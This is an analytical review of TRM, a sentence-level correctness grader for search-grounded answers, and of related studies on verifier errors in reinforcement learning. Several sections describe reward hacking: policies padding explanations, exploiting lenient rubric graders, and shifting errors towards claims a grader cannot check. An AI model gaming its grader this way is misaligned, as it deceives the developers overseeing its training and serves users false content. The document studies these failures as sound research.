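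Differences this small could easily be chance. On 214 questions, a detection rate of 0.369 has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the whole gain. The comparison between graders is somewhat more precise than that, because they all judged the same answers. Ma and colleagues give one result per grader, with no repeat runs. They also kept the checkpoint with the highest detection rate and describe no separate validation set. If they chose it on the test questions, the scores are a little too high, especially for graders with many checkpoints.

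The paper's appendix also gives the share of all sentences that each grader labelled correctly. For the final model it is 86.3%, slightly less than the 87.9% from calling everything correct. Combined with the F1 scores, these shares reveal roughly how many sentences each grader flagged:

| Grader | Sentences flagged | Of these, really incorrect | Share of flags that are right | Share of errors caught |
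|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-supervised | 675 | 287 | 43% | 26% |
| TRM without reasons | 638 | 285 | 45% | 25% |
| TRM | 786 | 323 | 41% | 29% |
| TRM with reinforcement learning | 811 | 333 | 41% | 30% |

So the best version misses 70% of the errors, and most of its flags are false alarms.

The counts also cast some doubt on the benefit of the reasons. With them, TRM flagged 148 more sentences, but only 38 more of its flags were right, about one in four. That is enough to raise F1, because an extra flag helps whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F1, or about 16% here. A grader can therefore raise its score by flagging more sentences, without getting better at telling true ones from false ones. TRM without reasons might have done just as well if it had also flagged the next 148 sentences it found most doubtful, but nobody seems to have tried this. The detection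 rate is harder to raise this way because it depends on how answers rank against each other, and adding reasons improved it by three or four questions. But extra flags can help with ranking too, by breaking ties between answers that would otherwise have no flags.

TRM catches 30% of errors, which is within the range of other verifiers. According to *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), public tests for code flag 82% to 91% of wrong solutions, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flags only 9% to 13%. But the olympiad checker's few flags were nearly always right, so a developer could at least trust them.

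### Why rewarding correctness alone made it worse

Ma and colleagues trained the grader with three different rewards, starting from the supervised model each time. Rewarding correctness alone made the grader worse on both detection and F1. Rewarding correctness and faithfulness improved detection but not F1. Only the reward with the error bonus improved both. With the other two, F1 fell steadily during training.

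They say this is because the task leaves little to explore. A mathematics problem may have many valid solutions, so trying new ones can help. Here, getting from "the documents support this" to "this is true" takes few steps, and a grader that tries new lines of reasoning will mostly find bad reasons that happen to lead to the right label.

That may be part of it, but there is a simpler explanation. Rewarding correct labels is the same as rewarding accuracy, and when 87% of the sentences are correct, a grader can be accurate while flagging almost nothing. Suppose the grader gives a sentence a probability $p$ of being incorrect. Flagging it earns $p$ on average and passing it earns $1-p$, so flagging pays only if $p$ is above 50%. With a bonus $b$ for a catch and an equal penalty for a miss, flagging earns $p(1+b)$ and passing earns $1-p-pb$. Flagging then pays if

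$$p > \frac{1}{2(1+b)}.$$

If $b$ is 1, the threshold is 25%. The grader then flags a sentence with a 30% chance of being incorrect, which it would pass without the bonus. To get the highest F1, a grader should flag any sentence whose chance of being incorrect is above half the best F1 it can reach. For TRM that threshold is about 17%, so the bonus moves the grader's threshold closer to it.

*StepWiser* (2025) provides independent evidence. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to judge steps in mathematical solutions, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. When half the training steps were good, the judge scored 60.5 on a benchmark of finding the first wrong step. When 56.5% were good, it scored 47.9 and became too likely to call a step correct. Ma and colleagues' data are far more imbalanced. *StepWiser* fixed the imbalance by discarding surplus good steps,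 which would be awkward for TRM because it judges all the sentences of an answer together.

A bonus doesn't always prevent the problem. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to decide whether a document supports a claim. They then tried reinforcement learning with extra weight on the rarer label, which is much the same as a bonus. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2%, and the model increasingly accepted claims just because they reused the document's wording.

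Reinforcement learning improved *StepWiser* far more than TRM. *StepWiser* scored 60.5, compared with 35.7 for a judge that was trained by ordinary fine-tuning and wrote no reasoning. This fits the argument that exploration helps in mathematics. But *StepWiser* also used a learning rate 20 times higher than TRM's, so TRM may have had little chance to change during training.

### Weak points in the labels

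The correctness annotator saw the faithfulness label before deciding, and people's judgments tend to shift towards a label they have seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed this in crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, but leaves open whether experts are less susceptible. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) gives a similar warning about people who review someone else's labels.

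If this happened here, annotators will have marked some false sentences as correct because the documents supported them, which is the kind of error TRM was built to catch. The test labels come from the same procedure, so a grader that relied too heavily on faithfulness would score well because of it, and the test wouldn't reveal the problem. A small check would be to have new annotators judge a few hundred sentences without seeing the faithfulness labels.

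Ma and colleagues also don't report how many of the incorrect sentences were faithful. That number affects how much TRM can add to a plain faithfulness check, which they didn't include as a baseline. A perfect faithfulness check would flag every unfaithful sentence and no others. If half of the incorrect test sentences and a fifth of the correct ones were unfaithful, its F1 would be 0.34, about the same as TRM's. If the shares were nine-tenths and one-tenth, its F1 would be 0.69.

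TRM learned from faithfulness labels and scores far below 0.69. Either it judges faithfulness poorly, or faithfulness only weakly predicts correctness in this data. TRM's accuracy on the faithfulness labels would help show which is true, but the paper doesn't report it.

TRM's instructions list "reasonable inference" under both faithful and unfaithful sentences, so half a point of reward can depend on which label the annotator happened to choose. The correctness label is unaffected, since both entries treat such a sentence as correct.

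A more serious problem is the rule that an unfaithful sentence is incorrect only if it "cannot be reasonably inferred from context or common sense". Many false statements can be reasonably inferred, such as that Orwell wrote *1984* in the year it was published. A grader that followed this rule literally would mark them correct. Supervised training probably reduces the problem, because the model also learns from the annotators' actual judgments.

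Finally, TRM can't search for information as the annotators could. Suppose an annotator marks a calorie count as wrong after looking it up in a food database. TRM never receives that page, so it has to rely on what it learned in training or on how the sentence sounds. Training on many such labels could teach it to make confident objections it can't check. Missing information may well be the main reason TRM overlooks so many errors. It's also unclear how well a careful person would do on this test, because Ma and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed.

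### Do the written reasons do any work?

Leaving out the reasons lowered TRM's F1 score by 1.5 points. Rao and colleagues found a much bigger effect for their small model. They had GPT-4o-mini write reasoning and a verdict for each of 30,400 training examples, then kept the 24,100 whose verdict matched the existing label. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1% when trained with the reasoning and 57.5% when trained on the verdicts alone. Guessing would give 50%.

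That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. On a set of scientific claims, the version without reasoning scored 21.7%, far below chance, which suggests that something went wrong with its output. An earlier 7-billion-parameter checker that writes no reasoning scored 77.4% on the main test, so a fairer reading is that reasoning let a small model match a larger one. The task was also only to judge whether a document supports a claim, which TRM does before it judges correctness.

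Even where reasons raise the score, they may not determine the verdict. TRM's annotators presumably decided first and wrote their explanations afterwards, and these explanations can reveal the verdict at once. The note on the ham sausage, for example, opens by stating that the information is correct. A grader that learns to write such notes commits to a verdict in the first few words, before any reasoning, and the label that follows only repeats it. The reason TRM gave for accepting the sausage's 212 kcal was that the content is correct and fits common knowledge, which barely supports the verdict. Its objection to the E-Commerce Law sentence is better because it identifies a specific mistake.

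Reinforcement learning can make a grader's reasons worse when it rewards only the verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured what share of human annotators' reasons for preferring an answer also appeared in a grader's explanation. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share from 25% to 21%. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. When they multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, the share of human reasons matched rose to 37%, and a 14-billion-parameter grader averaged 82.9% on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% after training on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the grader's verdicts stopped agreeing with its reasoning.

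A grader choosing between two answers can easily guess the right one, whereas bad reasoning in mathematics rarely leads to the right number. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 20% to 30% of graders' right choices between two answers come with a flawed critique. In one example, a grader picked the better account of the causes of the French Revolution for its structure and wrote that both accounts were factually correct. The human annotator had preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors.

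TRM's correctness label also has two options, and always guessing "correct" would be right 87% of the time. TRM's low learning rate and its penalty for drifting from the supervised model presumably kept the reasons from changing much, but Ma and colleagues don't measure this. They had a human reason for every training sentence, so they could have rewarded TRM for agreeing with it.

One way to test TRM's reasons would be to replace a reason with one that argues the opposite and see whether the correctness label changes. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a related experiment that planted misleading labels in the prompts of language-model judges. With one prompting method, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts followed the planted label almost completely, but with another, most judges' verdicts hardly changed. TRM writes its own faithfulness label just before the reason and the verdict, so a wrong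 label could distort both.

### Longer reasoning in mathematics

ThinkPRM, a checker for mathematical solutions, reasons at much greater length. To train it, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, had an existing reasoning model write step-by-step checks of solutions that Lightman and colleagues' annotators had labelled. They kept 1,000 checks that weren't too long and matched the human label on every step, and fine-tuned models on them.

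ThinkPRM was trained on only about 8,000 step labels, but it was better at finding wrong steps than a conventional process-supervised model trained on 712,000, by up to 8 points of F1. Outside mathematics, it was also better at picking correct solutions, by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 points on programming problems, though the physics test had only 86 questions.

The human step labels mattered even though no human wrote a reason. When Khalifa and colleagues instead kept every check whose final verdict was right, they had about twice as many examples but got a clearly worse checker. This supports labelling answers sentence by sentence, as Ma and colleagues did. It also suggests getting reasons more cheaply by having a model write them and keeping those that lead to the annotator's label.

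ThinkPRM's checks usually run to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and its accuracy improves further when it has to check its work again. TRM starts from the same family of reasoning models, but its training targets contain only a sentence or two of reasoning per sentence judged, so it may lose much of the ability to reason at length. Longer reasoning could help with errors of logic, such as treating a publication date as the date of writing, but it would help less with missing facts. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to check a step, whereas a grader can't work out the number of calories in a sausage by reasoning. ThinkPRM's gains would therefore probably carry over only partly to factual answers.

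Khalifa and colleagues also describe a fault they call "step label interference". After ThinkPRM marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong. That is often reasonable in a proof, but a false sentence about an engine-room fire is no reason to doubt a later sentence about the death toll. TRM labels all the sentences of an answer, about eleven on average, in one list, so it could have the same fault. Judging each sentence in a separate run would avoid this but take about eleven times as many runs.

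## What happens when a model is trained on a grader's scores

TRM misses about 70% of the false sentences in a fixed set of answers. It might still train a policy well, since training only requires scores that are higher, on average, for true sentences than for false ones. Ma and colleagues tested this.

### Training a policy with TRM

The policy was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. It received a question with search results and was instructed to base its answer mainly on those results. TRM then marked each sentence of the answer as correct (1) or incorrect (0).

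Since a policy could satisfy a reward for correctness alone with very short, uninformative answers, Ma and colleagues added a preference score. For each question, they chose an answer with perfect marks from TRM as an anchor. A second model compared the policy's answer with the anchor, and the score was positive if the policy's answer was better and negative if it wasn't. The reward for sentence $k$ of answer $i$ is

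$$r_{i,k} = c_{i,k} + \beta P_i,$$

where $c_{i,k}$ is TRM's mark and $P_i$ is the preference score, which is the same for every sentence of the answer. Ma and colleagues weighted correctness and preference 1 to 2.

They don't give the size of the preference score. If it is +1 or −1 and $\beta$ is 2, the rewards are:

| | TRM marks the sentence correct | TRM marks it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer beats the anchor | 3 | 2 |
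| Answer loses to the anchor | −1 | −2 |

With these numbers, preference matters more than correctness. If half the answers to a question beat the anchor and TRM marks nine in ten sentences correct, the mean reward is 0.9. A sentence marked incorrect then gets an advantage of +1.1 if its answer wins, while a sentence marked correct gets −1.9 if its answer loses. TRM's marks determine the sign of the advantage only when all the answers to a question win or all of them lose.

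Perfect marks from TRM are also weak evidence that every sentence in an answer is true. On its test set, TRM passed about 94% of true sentences and 70% of false ones. If its errors are independent, an answer with eleven sentences, all true, gets perfect marks 51% of the time, and an answer with ten true sentences and one false one gets them 38% of the time. Some anchors will therefore contain mistakes, though this probably does little harm when the anchor only sets a standard of usefulness.

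Ma and colleagues trained policies on two sets of Chinese questions, 9,423 from Tencent's search engine and 8,618 from the public dataset CRUD. The Tencent test has 94 hard questions, each with at least one known wrong answer, and the CRUD test has 100 chosen at random. GPT-4.1 checked every sentence in the answers. It also compared the usefulness of each answer with that of the base model's answer, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. A win or loss counted only if both verdicts agreed.

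| Reward | Tencent: fully correct | Tencent: mean sentence score | Tencent: wins–losses | CRUD: fully correct | CRUD: mean sentence score | CRUD: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48 | 0.8876 | – | 66 | 0.9075 | – |
| Preference only | 53 | 0.8672 | 34–28 | 76 | 0.9182 | 76–6 |
| TRM only | 50 | 0.8878 | 33–27 | 84 | 0.8945 | 79–7 |
| Both | 59 | 0.9158 | 43–20 | 86 | 0.9489 | 85–3 |

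The two rewards together did best on every measure. The paper's headline gain in correctness of "up to 30.3%" is the relative increase from 66 to 86 on CRUD, a rise of 20 percentage points.

The correctness gain on Tencent could easily be chance. By a simple test of two proportions, if the base model and the trained policy were equally good, a gap as large as 48 to 59 would appear about one time in ten, and a gap as large as 66 to 86 on CRUD about one time in a thousand. A paired test would suit the data better, because both models answered the same questions, but it requires results for each question. The usefulness gain on Tencent is more convincing than the correctness gain, since 43 wins to 20 losses would be rare between equal models.

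On CRUD, training with TRM alone raised the number of fully correct answers from 66 to 84 but lowered the mean sentence score from 0.9075 to 0.8945. The mean fell because the remaining flawed answers were much worse. On average, 73% of the sentences in the base model's 34 flawed answers were correct, compared with 34% in the TRM-only policy's 16.

Shorter answers could explain this, since a one-sentence answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, but Ma and colleagues don't report answer lengths. If the answers did get shorter, that didn't hurt them in GPT-4.1's judgments of usefulness, where the TRM-only policy won about as often as the policy trained on preference alone. That may be partly because the usefulness criteria count redundant information as a flaw. TRM alone didn't produce useless answers, so the case for adding a preference score rests on how well the two rewards worked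 together.

GPT-4.1's verdicts only partly check whether an answer is true. It is instructed to judge from the reference materials it is given and its own knowledge, so it could accept a false sentence that the materials support. For the Tencent test, people also gave it wrong answers with the mistakes marked, which helps it catch those mistakes but not new ones. The paper prints only one prompt for comparing two answers, so the preference reward and the usefulness test probably use the same criteria.

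Ma and colleagues didn't train a policy on TRM's faithfulness labels alone, so the experiment can't show whether a correctness reward corrects over-reliance on documents. They also didn't train one with the outcome-supervised or process-supervised grader, so it is unclear whether TRM's small lead in finding errors affects the policy. Nor did they test the policies on documents known to be false, whereas Si and colleagues did this with CANOE.

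### Which sentences get the credit

Ma and colleagues also don't test whether scoring each sentence works better than giving the whole answer the average score. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) test this in *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, using a method called CorVer that doesn't need a language model to judge truth.

CorVer scores a sentence by how often Wikipedia mentions its subject and object together. A small model extracts the two, for example "Dali" and "Key Bridge", and software counts the places where their words appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. The sentence gets a penalty if the count is zero and a small bonus if it is 20 or more. The model being trained answers from memory, and its reward also includes a larger term for matching the known answer.

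Fan and colleagues removed parts of this reward in turn while training Llama-3.2-3B. These are its average accuracies over five question sets:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.3% |
| Right answer only | 32.6% |
| Wikipedia counts only | 32.5% |
| Both, with the counts averaged over the whole answer | 35.5% |
| Both, with each count applied to its own sentence | 37.7% |

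The counts added 5.2 points to the right-answer reward when each sentence received its own count, and 2.9 points when the whole answer received the average. So a little over half the benefit came from having the extra information, and the rest from applying it to the right sentence. This is decent evidence for sentence-level credit, though it comes from one small model answering short factual questions.

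CorVer raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of six models and five question sets. With two Qwen3 models, it also achieved higher average accuracy than four other rewards and cut training time by a factor of 5.5 to 10.4. The other rewards use neural models to check facts, which is much slower than looking up a count, as CorVer does.

*FARCA* (2026) scores individual facts in the policy's reasoning against evidence, weights the scores by reliability, and averages them. It then adds this average to a reward for the right answer.

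CorVer counts how often a sentence's subject and object appear together on Wikipedia but ignores the relation between them, so "The Dali hit the Key Bridge" and "The Dali missed the Key Bridge" get the same count. Many passages presumably mention both *1984* and 1949, so a sentence wrongly saying that Orwell wrote the book in 1949 could earn the bonus. A true fact about an obscure person may have a count of zero. Fan and colleagues labelled 700 sentences by hand and found that 81% of those with a count of 20 or more were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero.

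They argue that the counts still have an advantage over a language model as a grader, because a grader trained on much the same text as the policy may have failed to learn the same facts. This is plausible, but their results don't clearly show that CorVer helps most with the facts models are least likely to have learned. On PopQA, accuracy rose by 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and by 7.0 points for the least popular quarter.

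Open questions have no known answer to reward, so the relevant row for them is "Wikipedia counts only", where the gain is about two points. The larger gains came when the right-answer reward could override a misleading count.

### Why fixed tests don't predict training

Two graders can do equally well on fixed answers and still have opposite effects on the policies they train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model. The two scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while one trained on RRM-32B's got worse even as its reward rose.

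On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave bad reasons for right verdicts 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Comparing two graders can't show that the reasons caused the difference. But Lai and colleagues also trained graders to match reference reasons as well as verdicts, and policies trained with those graders did better.

A grader's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding deliberate faults to an exact checker for sums with decimals. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final accuracy. Rejecting right answers in one format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

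Accepting a particular kind of wrong answer was worse. When the checker passed near misses, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, and the policy stopped learning. When it passed any answer containing a certain word, the outcome depended on the word. One word fitted easily into a normal solution, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another led the policy to use a method that got the calculations wrong, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy with the exact checker was 85.6%.

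Those percentages appear in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies that reaches much the same conclusion. According to the survey, language models that grade answers err mostly by accepting answers they should reject, which is more dangerous than the opposite error when a policy can learn what they accept. The survey includes Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, which ended up rewarding gibberish. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

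A fault can also come from what the grader fails to check. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small policy to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Software can work out exactly which facts caused each decision, so each explanation can be given an exact score for quality. They trained the policy with a flawed grader that checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. This grader did not penalize extra facts, so the policy padded its explanations with them. The flawed grader's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871.

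### Rubrics and wrongly credited criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked a grader's errors during training on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. It compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Three leading models from different companies graded the same answers as a reference panel, but their grades did not affect the training.

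Every 25 training steps, one study measured what share of the criteria the grader had just begun to credit were rejected by all three members of a panel. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science questions. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medical questions and between 19% and 28% for science questions. Before training, the weak grader had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, so testing the grader only before training would have badly understated the problem.

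The weak grader typically gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, only implied it, or was roughly on topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, support the panel's view. The policy trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

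The rubrics' flaws remained even with a better grader. On medical questions, the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained model 85.8% of the time when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model 78.4% of the time without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they scored 0.85 points lower for factual correctness on a seven-point scale and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

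Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Longer answers meet more criteria and contain more false claims. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once.

### When the reward rises and correctness falls

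Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are false. If the grader never rejects a true answer, the share of true answers is $p(1-q)$. It falls as training goes on whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards false ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers become acceptable. The reward is $p$ alone, so it can keep rising whether correctness goes up or down.

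A small example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a question has three possible answers: a true one, a false one that the grader accepts and a false one that it rejects. Acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0. If training directly adjusts a separate score for each answer and always follows the average update, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{f}{t^*} = (1-t^*-f)(f-t^*),$$

where $t^*$ is the probability of the true answer and $f$ that of the accepted false one. The false answer gains on the true one whenever it is the more common of the two, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. Here are two cases in which the grader accepts 40% of answers at the start:

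| | At the start | When the grader accepts 90% | When the grader accepts 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted falsehood rare: true answer | 36% | 87% | 98% |
| Accepted falsehood rare: accepted false answer | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Accepted falsehood common: true answer | 12% | 14% | 6% |
| Accepted falsehood common: accepted false answer | 28% | 76% | 93% |

When a falsehood that the grader accepts starts out common, the true answer's probability first rises to about 16% and then falls. In both cases the reward climbs from 40% towards 100%, so a developer can't tell the cases apart by looking at the reward.

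The tipping point in this example is one half, but it can be lower in a real network because one update changes many answers at once. An update that favours true answers over rejected ones may also favour false answers that the grader accepts. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were false at the start. When 30% were false, it improved and then declined, and when 50% were false, it declined throughout.

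Moya and colleagues also tried this with a half-billion-parameter language model. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that made it easy to give a wrong answer with the right ending. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of right answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepted. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right. They designed the task to go wrong, so the result shows how bad the problem can get but is little evidence of how common it is.

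They also prove that the training record can't, in general, show whether the accepted answers are true. It contains only the policy's answers, the grader's verdicts and quantities computed from them, so it would be the same if every accepted answer were true or if half were false.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They measured how closely the policy's ordinary answers resembled the ones it wrote with the rubric in its prompt. Within each run, this similarity had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and under the weak grader it stopped improving in mid-training. This result is consistent with the proof, which only rules out a guarantee. The measure can work when the policy interprets the rubric more accurately than the grader does, but it can't detect a factual error shared by the policy and the rubric's author.

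### A grader that misses most false sentences

If TRM's errors were random, training on its marks would still push the policy towards the truth, only slowly. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors multiply the training signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the chance that the grader accepts something false and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects something true. For TRM these are about 0.70 and 0.06, so $J$ is 0.24. The signal is about a quarter as strong as a perfect grader's, but it points the right way.

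The starting mix is also favourable. About 888 of every 1,000 sentences that the base model wrote on the Tencent test were true. If TRM judges them as accurately as it judged its own test set, the result is roughly:

| | TRM accepts | TRM flags |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 836 | 52 |
| False sentences | 79 | 33 |

Only about 9% of the sentences that TRM accepts are false, which may be why such a weak grader did the policy no obvious harm. The possible benefit is also small. Even if training removed every sentence that TRM flags, the share of true sentences would rise only from 88.8% to 91.4%, and most of the removed sentences would be true. The policy trained on both rewards reached 91.6%, close to this estimate, but the match may well be a coincidence because the policy trained on TRM alone stayed at 88.8%.

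The 9% is an average, and accepted falsehoods could be common on particular questions, which are the ones where a correctness grader is most needed. Suppose every search result repeats the same legal error, the policy copies it into 70% of its answers, and TRM accepts it. Training would then make the error more likely, much as in the unfavourable case above, even while the average over all questions improved.

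TRM's errors are probably not random either. It can't search, so it is more likely to miss a false claim about something obscure than one that contradicts well-known facts. A policy trained on its scores could learn to shift its mistakes towards claims that TRM can't check. Ma and colleagues used a low learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which would limit this, and GPT-4.1's scores show no collapse. But they report scores only for the finished policies, so their results don't show whether TRM's scores and GPT-4.1's began to diverge during training.

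As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers for truth and using the results to correct the updates. In their digit task, auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them brought it to 95.2%. Those audits were always right, unlike human fact-checking. For TRM, the auditors would have to check the sentences it accepts, since those contain the errors that training could reinforce. At the rates above, about one in every twelve sentences they checked would be false.
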